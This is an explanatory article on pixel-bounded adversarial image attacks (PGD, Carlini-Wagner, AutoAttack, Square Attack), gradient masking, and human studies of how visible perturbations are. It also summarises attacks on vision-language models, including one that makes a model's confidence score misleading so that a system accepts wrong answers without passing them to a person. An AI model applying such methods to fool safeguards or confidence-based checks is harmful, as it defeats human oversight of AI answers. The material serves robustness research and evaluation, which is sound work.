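| Stage | First value | Second value | Third value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 100 | 180 | 252 |
| Range within 8 levels | 92 to 108 | 172 to 188 | 244 to 260 |
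| Random start (+3, −5, +6) | 103 | 175 | 258 |
| Clip to the valid range, 0 to 255 | 103 | 175 | 255 |
| Step 1, with signs +, −, + | 107 | 171 | 259 |
| Clip to within 8 levels | 107 | 172 | 259 |
| Clip to the valid range | 107 | 172 | 255 |
| Step 2, with signs +, +, − | 111 | 176 | 251 |
| Clip to within 8 levels | 108 | 176 | 251 |
| Clip to the valid range | 108 | 176 | 251 |

The signs for the second and third values change at the second step because the network's gradient is different at the new point. FGSM would have used only the signs at the original image. If those were +, − and +, it would have produced 108, 172 and 255.

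Projection moves a point to the nearest point in an allowed region. It takes substantial computation for some regions, but the per-pixel limit defines a box, so projection only requires clipping each colour value to its own allowed range. Clipping gives the nearest point because the squared distance between two images is a sum with one term for each colour value, and each term can be minimised separately. The valid range from 0 to 1 also applies to each value separately, so the attack can enforce both limits at once by clipping each value x + δ to the range from max(0, x − ε) to min(1, x + ε).

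Projection onto an L2 budget shrinks every change, while projection onto a per-pixel limit shrinks only the changes that exceed it. Suppose an attack proposes changes of 6 and 8 levels, which have an L2 norm of 10. With an L2 budget of 5, the nearest allowed changes are 3 and 4. With a per-pixel limit of 7, they are 6 and 7.

### Rounding to whole levels

Attack programs usually treat colour values as continuous numbers, so an attack that stops just past the boundary between two classes may fail once the program rounds its result to whole levels. Carlini and Wagner therefore counted an attack as successful only if the image still fooled the network after rounding. When rounding made an attack fail, they changed one pixel value at a time until it worked again, which always succeeded. They noted that rounding rarely matters for FGSM at an ε of 0.1, or about 25 levels, but can't be ignored when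 the changes are only a level or two.

Rounding can also push a change past the limit. If the original image has whole levels and the limit is 8/255, the ends of each pixel's allowed range are whole levels too, so rounding never takes a pixel outside its range. But a limit of 0.031 is about 7.9 levels. A change of that size rounds up to 8, which exceeds the limit, so the attacker has to round it down to 7.

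### Searching for the smallest sufficient limit

PGD starts with a fixed limit and looks for any error within it. The L-infinity attack by Carlini and Wagner instead looks for the smallest limit at which it can force a chosen wrong answer. The obvious approach is to minimise a sum of two terms, one for the size of the perturbation and one for how far the network is from the target answer:

‖δ‖∞ + c · f(x + δ)

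Here f compares the scores that the network computes before the softmax. It is positive while some other class scores higher than the target, and it reaches zero when the target's score equals the highest score among the other classes. The constant c sets the weight of f relative to the size of the perturbation.

Ordinary gradient descent does badly on this sum, because the L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change. If one colour value has changed by 0.5 and another by 0.499, the first term reduces only the 0.5. At the next step the other change may be the larger one, and the search can go back and forth between the two without making progress.

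Carlini and Wagner replaced the norm with a penalty on every change above a threshold τ:

Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0) + c · f(x + δ)

The threshold τ starts at 1, which allows any change. Whenever the search finds a solution with all changes below τ, the program multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when it can no longer get every change below τ. Reaching a limit of 0.013 takes about 42 reductions. The program starts c at a very small value and doubles it until the attack succeeds.

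On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with randomly chosen target classes, the new attack always succeeded, and the largest change to a pixel averaged 0.013, or about 3 levels. FGSM succeeded on 51% of the images and averaged 0.029 on those. A repeated version of FGSM did almost as well as the new attack. It also always succeeded, with an average of 0.014. The gap was wider on ImageNet, where the new attack averaged 0.006 and the repeated FGSM 0.01. Most of the improvement over plain FGSM therefore came from taking many steps, which both of the stronger attacks do.

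### AutoAttack and its four parts

Poorly chosen settings for a PGD attack, such as the step size or the loss, can make a weak network look strong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to remove the need to choose them. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the network as failing on an image if any of them succeeds.

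| Attack | What it looks for | Information it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss | Any wrong answer within the limit | Gradients |
| Auto-PGD with a ratio loss | Each of nine chosen wrong answers | Gradients |
| FAB (fast adaptive boundary) | The smallest perturbation that gives each of nine wrong answers | Gradients |
| Square Attack | Any wrong answer within the limit | Only the network's output scores |

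Auto-PGD adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the limit, which can move a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other, and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if a whole interval between checks at the same step size brought no improvement. This lets it search widely at first and then refine the best image it has found.

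*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of gradients. It starts by dividing the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide and randomly adding either ε or −ε to each colour channel of each stripe. It then picks a square at a random position and, for each channel, adds either 2ε or −2ε to every value inside it. After clipping, all the values in one channel of the square are at the same end of their range. For example, when the attack adds 2ε, a value at −ε moves to +ε, and a value already at +ε would go to 3ε but is clipped back to +ε. If the new image brings the network closer to a wrong answer, the attack keeps the square, and otherwise it discards it. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

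This method suits a per-pixel limit because nearly every value can stay at the edge of its allowed range throughout the attack. The L2 version is more complicated because it has to remove changes from one part of the image before it can change another part more.

### How blocked gradients make a defence look strong

Attacks that follow gradients can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with robustness. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is:

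−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ

Here p_y is the probability of the correct class, z_y is its score before the softmax, and the sum runs over the wrong classes. When p_y is close to 1, 1 − p_y and the probabilities of the wrong classes are close to zero, so the gradient is also close to zero.

Suppose the correct one of two classes scores 5 higher than the other. The wrong class then has a probability of 0.7%, and the gradient is small but usable. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the network's answer for any image, but it widens the gap to 500. The probability of the wrong class falls to about 10 to the power −217, which the standard 32-bit number format stores as zero. The gradient and its sign are then exactly zero, so PGD doesn't move. The network is as easy to fool as before, but this attack can no longer find the errors. Researchers call this gradient masking.

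Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly all the entries in its gradients were zero, and PGD hardly lowered its accuracy. Dividing its class scores by a constant made the same attack far more effective. AutoAttack's ratio loss avoids the problem by dividing the gap between the correct class and the best wrong class by the gap between the first and third highest scores. For scores of 10, 8 and 5, with the correct class first, the ratio is 2/5, and it stays the same if all three scores are multiplied by 100.

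Other defences block gradients in different ways, and no single attack works against all of them. The table gives the percentage of images that each of four CIFAR-10 networks still classified correctly in Croce and Hein's tests. The limit was 8/255 for the first two networks and 0.031 for the others. The third network is the defence with the vanishing gradients.

| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, ratio loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
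|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Trained with a new loss | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Very large scores | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Discontinuous output | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

On the adversarially trained network, the three attacks that use gradients nearly agreed, and Square Attack, which has less information because it doesn't use them, did worse. On the second network, the cross-entropy attack alone would have given a robust accuracy of 89.5%, when the true figure was zero. The fourth network's output jumps abruptly as the image changes, so its gradients are unreliable. FAB found no errors on it, while Square Attack did better than any of the others, and a longer run of Square Attack on 500 images lowered the accuracy to 8%. When an attack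 without gradients beats attacks that use them, the gradients are probably misleading.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic networks and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. They presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

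### Changing a model's confidence but not its answer

Attackers can use the same steps to raise or lower any number that a model computes from an image. Researchers have used image perturbations to bypass the safeguards of vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) instead tried to make a model's confidence score misleading without changing a single character of its answer. Some systems accept an answer only if this score is high enough and otherwise pass the question to a person.

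The attack used PGD with a limit of 8/255 and full access to the model. It lowered the confidence score when the answer was correct and raised it when the answer was wrong. The program clipped every step to the limit and the valid range, and stored the final image with 8-bit values. It then had the model answer again and rejected any image that changed the reply. Of 120,000 final images, about 6% were identical to the originals, nearly all because rounding had removed the whole perturbation.

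The main experiments covered four models, three sets of questions and seven measures of confidence, for a total of 84 combinations. The measures used the probabilities that the model gave to its own words or the numbers inside its network. The main results did not include confidence that a model expresses in words. Each measure was judged by how often a correct answer scored higher than a wrong one, which would happen 50% of the time with a useless measure. Before the attack, the typical figure was 72% to 83%, depending on the model and the questions. Under attack, it was 9% or less in every case, and 83 of the 84 combinations fell below 50%.

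That attacker knew which answers were correct. An attacker who doesn't know can treat high initial confidence as a sign of a correct answer. In tests of this version on two of the measures, the figure fell to between 26% and 46%. A simulated system that normally accepted 10% of wrong answers accepted up to 84.8% of the rest under attack. But the attack needs access to the model's gradients and a separate search for every image, and the perturbations transferred poorly to other models. Saving the images as medium-quality JPEGs removed between a quarter and two-thirds of the attacker's influence over the score.

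Khanmohammadi and colleagues also measured how much the images had changed with two automatic measures of visual similarity. LPIPS compares how a trained network responds to two images, and a lower number means they are more alike. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and identical images score 1. The perturbed images averaged 0.067 on LPIPS and 0.892 on SSIM. For comparison, saving an image as a high-quality JPEG gave an LPIPS of 0.006, and cropping it by two pixels and resizing it gave 0.074. The researchers describe the perturbation as small but do not claim it is invisible, because close inspection reveals it in a minority of the images.

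## Why small, even changes are thought to escape the eye

The L-infinity norm measures changes to the numbers in an image file, but people see light on a screen. The reasons to expect a small perturbation to go unnoticed come partly from how computers store images and partly from research on human vision.

### The precision argument

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the norm by first considering how images are stored. An 8-bit image file can't record differences smaller than one level. If every change is too small for the camera or the file to record, the original and the altered image are stored as the same data, and there is no good reason for a classifier to treat them differently.

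This argument suits a per-pixel limit because the file rounds each colour value separately. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 0.4 of a level, the L2 norm of the perturbation is about 22 levels, yet rounding removes all of it. Rounding does not remove a change of 22 levels to a single value, although the L2 norm is the same.

The argument that image files round small changes away only covers changes of up to about one level, and strictly only half a level, since a change of 0.7 rounds up to 1. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8 levels, which a file can store. The case for limits of 4 or 8 levels on photographs must therefore depend on the eye missing the changes.

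### What the eye can detect

A just noticeable difference is the smallest change that people detect at least half the time. According to Weber's law, this difference is a fixed proportion of the starting intensity over a wide range:

ΔI / I = k

If k were 2%, a patch giving off 100 units of light would need 2 more units before people noticed a difference, and a patch giving off 10 would need 0.2.

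The same step in pixel level changes a screen's light by a larger proportion in dark areas than in bright ones. On a screen that follows the common sRGB standard, raising a grey patch from level 200 to 208 adds about 9% to its light, while raising it from 50 to 58 adds about 33%. The same 8-level change can therefore be easier to see in a dark area. Room light reflected from the screen narrows the gap between the two percentages, and Weber's law, by which visibility depends on proportional change, fails in near darkness.

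Visibility also depends on a pattern's spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the visual field. One degree covers about 1 cm of a screen 60 cm away. To measure this effect, researchers show people soft-edged stripes and find the lowest contrast at which they can still detect them. Contrast sensitivity is 1 divided by that contrast.

Sensitivity is highest at middle frequencies and falls on both sides. *Quality Index for Stereoscopic Images by Separately Evaluating Adding and Subtracting* uses this formula, where ω is the frequency and the peak is about 1:

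H(ω) = (0.31 + 0.69ω) · exp(−0.29ω)

An ordinary monitor with 96 pixels per inch shows about 40 pixels per degree at 60 cm. The formula then gives these values:

| Width of each stripe | Cycles per degree | Sensitivity, as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 40 pixels | 0.5 | 57% |
| 8 pixels | 2.5 | 99% |
| 2 pixels | 10 | 40% |
| 1 pixel | 20 | 4% |

Stripes one pixel wide would need more than 20 times the contrast of stripes eight pixels wide to be equally detectable. This is the main reason to expect fine noise to escape notice. But the formula is a simplification. Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024), in *castleCSF*, combined measurements from 18 studies and found that sensitivity also depends on the background's brightness and colour, and on the pattern's size, colour and distance from the point where the viewer is looking. Sensitivity also declines with age.

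Those measurements use plain backgrounds. In a photograph, existing detail can hide a change, an effect called masking. Oluk and Geisler (2023), in *Effects of target-amplitude and background-contrast uncertainty*, describe the classic result that the contrast people need to detect a pattern rises in proportion to the contrast of the noise around it.

Zhang, Seemiller and Geisler (2023) report a similar rule for natural backgrounds in *Phase-dependent asymmetry of pattern masking in natural images*. The threshold for detecting a pattern is proportional to the product of the background's luminance, its contrast and its similarity to the pattern. Similarity means having detail of the same fineness and orientation. If a patch of grass has ten times the contrast of a patch of sky and the other two factors are equal, a change to the grass has to be ten times as strong before people see it.

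### What a cap adds

A per-pixel limit stops any single pixel from standing out. An L1 limit of 4, by contrast, lets an attacker turn a few colour values from black to full brightness, and a bright dot on a dark area is easy to spot. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, show a photograph in which an attack without a per-pixel limit changed only 0.04% of the pixels, but every changed pixel is clearly visible. *SparseFool* (2018) describes another attack on a few pixels, which makes its changes less noticeable by keeping every value within 10 levels of the original.

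But a cap doesn't always hide the changes. In another version of Croce and Hein's photograph, the attack changed 2.7% of the pixels under a uniform cap, and the changes were clearly visible. When the attack changed the same share of pixels but chose them according to the surrounding texture, Croce and Hein could no longer see the difference. They judged this from sample images, not from a test with viewers.

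### Two perturbations of the same size

Two attackers could each perturb a flat grey square of 64 by 64 pixels at level 128, shown on the monitor described above. One raises a random half of the pixels by 8 levels and lowers the rest by 8. The other adds vertical stripes eight pixels wide, alternately 8 levels lighter and 8 levels darker. Every pixel changes by 8 levels in both squares, so the two perturbations have the same L-infinity norm, as well as the same L0, L1 and L2 norms.

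The stripes are easier to see. They repeat 2.5 times per degree, close to the eye's peak sensitivity, and about four-fifths of their energy (squared contrast) is at that frequency. The random pattern spreads its energy across every frequency the screen can show, with only about 7% below 6 cycles per degree. The stripes also stand out more when pixels are averaged over small areas. An 8-by-8-pixel block inside a stripe differs from the original grey by 8 levels on average, while in a typical block of the random pattern the increases and decreases nearly cancel, leaving an average difference of about 1 level.

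A careful viewer may still see the random pattern as grain, because the flat square has no texture to mask it. Both patterns would be harder to see on a photograph of grass, and upright blades about as wide as the stripes would hide the stripes especially well.

### What the cap leaves out

The same limit applies to every part of the picture. Croce and Hein object that this limit has to be very small to hide changes in areas of even colour such as sky, where people easily spot almost any variation. It is then stricter than it needs to be in textured areas such as grass.

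Visibility also depends on which colour channel changes. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, took a bright green patch (red 15, green 240, blue 15) and added random noise of up to 15 levels to the green channel of one copy and identical noise to the blue channel of another. The noise was visible only in the green channel. On an sRGB screen, raising this patch's green value by 15 levels makes it about 15% brighter, while raising its blue value by 15 makes it only about 0.1% brighter.

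The same perturbation can be more or less visible depending on the screen and the viewing distance. At 40 pixels per degree, a CIFAR-10 picture is less than one degree wide, so people usually enlarge it. If the program enlarges it eight times without smoothing, each original pixel becomes a block eight screen pixels wide. Noise that alternated 20 times per degree then alternates 2.5 times, and the viewer's sensitivity to it rises from 4% to 99% of its peak.

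*A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* (Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2026) lists ten basic properties of early human vision for testing neural networks. These properties include the response to brightness described by Weber's law, separate contrast sensitivities for brightness and colour, and masking by similar textures. The L-infinity norm takes none of these into account.

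### Neither necessary nor sufficient

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argued that closeness in the L0, L2 or L-infinity norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. By their account, two images can look alike even if the distance between them exceeds the limit, and can look different even if it doesn't.

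A shift of one pixel is enough to refute the first claim. If a photograph contains a sharp edge between black and white, moving it sideways by one pixel turns some black pixels white. The L-infinity norm of that change is 1, the largest possible, although a viewer would hardly notice. Sharif and colleagues cite two small photographs from earlier work that had been slightly rotated and shifted. The changes had L-infinity norms of at least 0.87 and L2 norms of at least 15.83, about nine times the largest L2 norm possible under an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

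To test the second claim, the researchers asked 399 people to label 25 images each, choosing from ten categories. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw adversarial images that fooled a network but were not meant to fool people, and a third saw images altered by a similar amount but designed to fool both. For the L-infinity test, they used PGD on CIFAR-10 photographs with a limit of 0.1. After every step, they adjusted the image to raise its SSIM score for the second group or lower it for the third.

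| Norm and images | Size of change | Unaltered | Meant to fool only the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | Under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

People correctly labelled an average of 79% of the images when the attack arranged the changes one way and 36% when it arranged them another way, even though the network, attack method and L-infinity budget were the same. The budget alone therefore doesn't determine what people see.

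However, the experiment used large limits. A limit of 0.1 is about 25 levels, more than three times the usual 8, and an L2 limit of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. The experiment shows that limits of those sizes don't guarantee similarity, but not that anyone can make people mislabel a photograph by changing its values by 8 levels. Sharif and colleagues accept that a lower limit might guarantee similarity, but warn that attacks might then stop working. Attacks on ordinary networks still work at lower limits, since Carlini and Wagner needed changes of only about 3 levels on average, but the two networks in the experiment had been trained to resist attacks.

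The labeling test also couldn't prove that the changes were invisible, because people can label a photograph correctly while seeing that it is grainy.

If a limit allows changes that would lead most people to label an image differently, it also creates a problem for defenders, because adversarial training would teach a network to keep the original label.

### Replacements and their costs

Perceptual colour distance measures differences in the colours people see rather than in red, green and blue values. The standard formula, CIEDE2000, combines differences in lightness, hue and chroma (the strength of a colour), with weights taken from large studies of human viewers. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives the usual interpretation of the scale. A difference below 1 is imperceptible, one between 1 and 2 is visible on close examination, and one between 2 and 10 is visible at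 a glance.

Zhao and colleagues built two attacks that minimise the total of this distance over the whole image. The faster one takes a step to fool the network whenever the image is still classified correctly or, if the attack aims for a particular wrong label, doesn't yet have that label. Otherwise it takes a step to reduce the colour distance. They compared their attacks with existing ones on 1,000 photographs. The three attacks below succeeded every time.

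| Attack | Average largest change | Total colour distance |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sign steps, smallest L-infinity limit | 1.6 levels | 318 |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 8.5 levels | 114 |
| Faster colour-distance attack | 17.0 levels | 57 |

The L-infinity norm and the colour distance rank these attacks in opposite orders. But the colour-distance attack does best on the measure it was built to minimise, and Zhao and colleagues judged visibility from that measure and sample images, without a viewer study. The total colour distance can also be misleading because it is the L2 norm of the colour differences across 299 by 299 pixels. A total of 318 corresponds to a root-mean-square difference of 1.06 per pixel, roughly where differences start to become visible.

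An evaluator who adopts CIEDE2000 has to convert every image to another colour space, assume a particular kind of screen and give up enforcing the limit by simple clipping. The formula also compares one pixel at a time. It would give the random pattern and the stripes on the grey square the same total, because both contain equal numbers of lighter and darker pixels. Zhao and colleagues add that their method does poorly in smooth areas of weak colour.

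*Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses a method that needs less computation. It measures changes by ordinary Euclidean distance in a colour space designed to match perception, and it keeps them out of smooth areas. Zhao and colleagues consider that distance less faithful to human vision than CIEDE2000.

Texture-weighted budgets allow larger changes where the picture is already busy. Croce and Hein calculate the standard deviation of each pixel and its immediate neighbours, once horizontally and once vertically. The smaller value sets the pixel's allowance. A pixel gets no allowance if it is in an evenly coloured sky or on a perfectly straight vertical or horizontal edge, where a change would break the line.

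For greyscale images, a budget that varies across the image still gives each pixel a fixed range, so an attack can enforce it by clipping. Choosing the ranges is difficult. *Visual masking in natural scenes* measured detection thresholds for patches of 30 natural images and compared them with simple properties of each patch. Sharpness had a correlation of 0.7 with the thresholds, while every other property tested had a correlation below 0.52. *Masking in chrominance channels of natural images* found relatively high correlations for variance and edge density when the changes affected only colour. A budget based on one texture measure may therefore suit some changes much better than others.

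SSIM takes neighbouring pixels into account, but Sharif and colleagues found that it can still give similar images low scores and different images high ones. A slightly rotated and shifted image of a horse scored only 0.36 against the original, while a portrait with another actor's face swapped in scored 0.95. Adding random noise to the original portrait gave a lower score, 0.87, although the image still showed the same person.

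*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* cites evidence that LPIPS, which relies on a trained network, matches human judgements better than SSIM. But the LPIPS score depends on which network the evaluator chooses, and checking it requires running that network. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had raised a more fundamental problem with using network features to measure visual similarity. If two images that look identical can produce completely different responses in a network, the distance between those responses can't reliably measure how similar the images look to people.

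### A minimum test

Anyone with the original and altered image files can check an L-infinity limit by finding the largest difference between their pixel values, without choosing a screen, a viewer or a network. Croce and Hein say the norm is common in adversarial training because projection is easy. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) write in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that Goodfellow and his co-authors meant Lp limits as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped solutions would carry over to harder problems. Within a small enough limit, the correct label stays the same, so researchers can test a network on many new images without asking anyone to label them.

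Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the solutions had not carried over. They also questioned whether the limit described any real attacker. More than fifty papers on defences limited the attacker to small Lp changes to a randomly chosen image, often with security as the stated reason. Gilmer's group looked for a product or service where an attacker would need an altered image that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example.

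Real attackers usually have easier options than making small, even changes to an image. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers who want to see the match don't mind. A spammer can design an image from scratch. An attacker can knock over a stop sign to keep a self-driving car from recognising it.

Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They changed only background pixels away from the stroke, so people could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle. It required no knowledge of the network and typically needed only six tries to cause an error.

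An attacker may not need to change the image at all. The CIFAR-10 network in Sharif and colleagues' experiment classified 87.3% of ordinary test images correctly, so it got about one unaltered image in eight wrong. Many defences increase the error rate on unaltered images, and Gilmer and colleagues argue that this increase should count as a loss of security.

Goodfellow disagreed in a separate passage of the same paper. He argued that for security, the number of errors usually matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. He suggested weighing the two kinds of error by how often attackers are likely to appear. In one comparison using an L-infinity limit, a defended network was better than an undefended one only if attacks made up at least 7.1% of its inputs.

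How well the norm works as a minimum test depends on what the attacker controls. Someone who can edit the image file can make any change within the limit, so that person can fool a network that fails the test, even if cruder methods would also work. But an attacker who can only put stickers on a road sign can't set each pixel separately, so a failure under the L-infinity limit doesn't show that the stickers would succeed.

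## What people notice at each size of perturbation

Vision research explains why fine, faint noise is hard to see, but not how many levels the pixel values in a photograph can change before people notice. Many papers on attacks never test this. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found 27 widely cited ones that measured perturbations with a pixel norm. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norm matches human perception, half used it because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no reason.

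Several groups have since tested viewers at budgets from 1 to 16 levels, with very different results. At 8 levels, the share of altered images that people noticed ranged from 27% to more than 80%.

### Two photographs in succession

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, showed pairs of ImageNet photographs to people on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each image appeared for one second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second between them, and viewers answered whether the two were the same or different. Each test pair contained an original image and an attacked version of it. The study collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three budgets each.

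They also included pairs of identical images, and people called 4.1% of these different. Some of the "different" answers on attacked pairs must therefore have been false alarms too. If people who saw no change still answered "different" 4.1% of the time, the share who really saw a change is:

(share answering "different" − 0.041) / (1 − 0.041)

The table gives the results for two of the attacks, with the L2 budgets in levels.

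| L-infinity budget | Called different | Corrected | L2 budget | Called different | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 7% | 3% | 600 | 8% | 4% |
| 4 levels | 11% | 7% | 1,200 | 12% | 8% |
| 8 levels | 39% | 36% | 2,400 | 51% | 49% |

In a 224-by-224-pixel image, the three L2 budgets allow root-mean-square changes of about 1.5, 3.1 and 6.2 levels. The two norms give similar percentages partly because Laidlaw and colleagues grouped the budgets by how visible the changes were. Doubling the L-infinity budget from 4 to 8 levels made people about five times as likely to see the change.

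At similar visibility, the L2 attacks succeeded more often than the L-infinity attacks, fooling their target networks on 59% of images versus 44% with the middle budgets. However, the comparison is indirect because each kind of attack was tested on a different network, trained to resist that kind.

### Turning up a change until it shows

Sen and colleagues showed each participant photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. Participants pressed a key to alter the picture more strongly step by step, and stopped when it looked just noticeably different. They could step back to the original at any time. Four extra trials tested attention with a sudden, obvious change. The researchers analysed only the answers of the 42 participants, out of 68, who responded at the right point in all four.

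In eight of the ten kinds of change, every affected colour value moved the same number of levels towards the middle of the scale. For some of these, the table gives the median change at which viewers stopped.

| Photograph | Values that changed | Number of values | Median threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | Red values of random pixels | 288 | 57.5 levels |
| Panda | All three channels of random pixels | 288 | 31 levels |
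| Panda | Large square in the centre | 30,603 | 6 levels |
| Panda | Whole image | 268,203 | 9.5 levels |
| Cat | Red values of random pixels | 288 | 62 levels |
| Cat | Red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 levels |
| Cat | Small rectangle in the centre | 288 | 35 levels |
| Cat | Large square in the centre | 30,603 | 12 levels |

These results show that no pixel norm can measure visibility exactly, because norms ignore where in the picture the changes are. In the cat image, 288 red values had to change by 62 levels for people to notice when they were scattered, but by only 37 when they were around the eyes. In the panda image, people noticed a smaller change in the central square than in the whole image, even though the whole image has almost nine times as many values. Sen and colleagues suggest that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white animal.

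Of the norms tested, the 3-norm (the general formula with p = 3) came closest to human judgement. On the cat, the L-infinity thresholds were 62 levels for scattered red dots and 12 for the large square, a factor of five apart. The 3-norms of these two changes were much closer, at about 409 and 375. But the 3-norm fails badly in some cases. On the panda, a just-noticeable change had a 3-norm of about 188 for the large square and 613 for the whole image.

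The other two kinds of change came from real attacks. For FGSM on the panda, the median threshold was an L1 norm of 1,068,581, or about 4 levels per colour value. Since FGSM moves nearly every value by the same amount, half the viewers noticed it at an L-infinity budget of about 4 levels or less. On the macaw, people noticed PGD noise at a root-mean-square change of about 2.0 levels, but did not notice a uniform change to the whole image until about 8.5. The uniform change slightly lowers the picture's contrast everywhere and adds no grain.

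### Automatic measures of visibility

Sen and colleagues found that SSIM and the distance between features in a neural network's last hidden layer also didn't fit their viewers' judgements. On the macaw, the feature distance at the threshold was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for PGD, so a limit on this distance would treat two equally noticeable changes very differently.

Laidlaw and colleagues had more success with LPIPS. They computed it with a network called AlexNet and found a correlation of 0.94 between each attack's average LPIPS distance and the share of people who noticed the attack. The two findings are compatible because Laidlaw's group compared averages for attacks whose visibility ranged from 6% to 75%, while Sen's group compared unusual shapes of change at the same visibility, which is a harder test. LPIPS may therefore be useful for ranking common attacks, but the correlation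 doesn't give a distance below which changes are invisible in every picture.

### Two faces side by side

Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, used perturbations meant to stop an image generator trained on someone's photographs from reproducing that person's face. To check whether people could see the perturbations, they showed 26 volunteers 30 pairs of faces at each of three budgets. Each pair contained an original and an altered photograph, side by side. Viewers could answer that the first was altered, that the second was, or that both were the same, which was never correct.

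Viewers identified the altered face in 35% of pairs at 4/255, 60.8% at 8/255 and 88.3% at 16/255. Xu and colleagues treat 35% as chance, because random guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time. But people who see no difference have a good reason to answer "the same" instead of guessing. The true rate of detection depends on how often they did this:

| Budget | Correct answers | Saw the change, if others guessed evenly | Saw the change, if others answered "the same" |
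|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 35% | 2.5% | 35% |
| 8/255 | 60.8% | 41% | 60.8% |
| 16/255 | 88.3% | 82% | 88.3% |

The result at 4/255 could therefore mean either that the perturbation is almost completely invisible or that a third of viewers detect it. A count of the "same" answers would show which is right, but the paper reports only the share of correct answers. The Z-scores it also reports don't help, because they are close to what you get by converting the same percentages to another scale.

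The paper also reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 59.95 decibels for protected images. This ratio compares the average size of a change with the full range of pixel values, and 59.95 decibels corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about a quarter of a level. An attack that takes repeated sign steps within a budget of 4 levels would normally change the image much more. If the figure is right and applies to the images in the viewing test, people were looking for changes far smaller than the budget allowed.

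### One image at a time

Viewers usually have no original to compare with. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to judge whether single photographs of birds, 224 by 224 pixels, had been altered. The instructions showed an unaltered image beside one altered by 8 levels, then an unaltered image beside one altered by a single level, to warn people that some changes would be hard to see. Each person then judged 50 images.

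People correctly flagged more than 80% of the images perturbed by up to 8 levels and a majority of those perturbed by up to 4, but they did poorly at 1 and 2 levels. Redgrave and Czajka concluded that attacks at 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as truly successful.

The task was probably easier than it would be outside the experiment, because viewers could compare versions of the same photograph from memory. The 50 images were ten photographs in five versions each: the original and attacks at 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. Four in five images were altered, so a person who always answered "altered" would have caught every attack and been right 80% of the time overall. Correcting the detection rates for guessing requires the exact rate of false alarms, which the paper shows only in a chart. If people had flagged 20% of the unaltered images, for example, a detection rate of 80% would fall to 75%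 after correction, and with 40% false alarms it would fall to 67%.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) reported much lower detection rates in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*. Their attack, M-Attack-V2, makes a vision-language model describe one picture as if it were another. They showed people 25 attacked and 25 unaltered images in random order, told them to look for perturbations, and averaged the results over ten groups. At 8/255, people flagged 27.4% of the attacked images and 6.9% of the unaltered ones. At 16/255, they flagged 42% of the attacked images and 2% of the unaltered ones. Correcting for these false alarms lowers the detection rates to 22% at 8/255 and 41% at 16/255.

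### Results by budget

Each percentage in the table is the share of attacked images or pairs that people identified in a test. The corrected figure is in brackets where the data are sufficient to calculate it.

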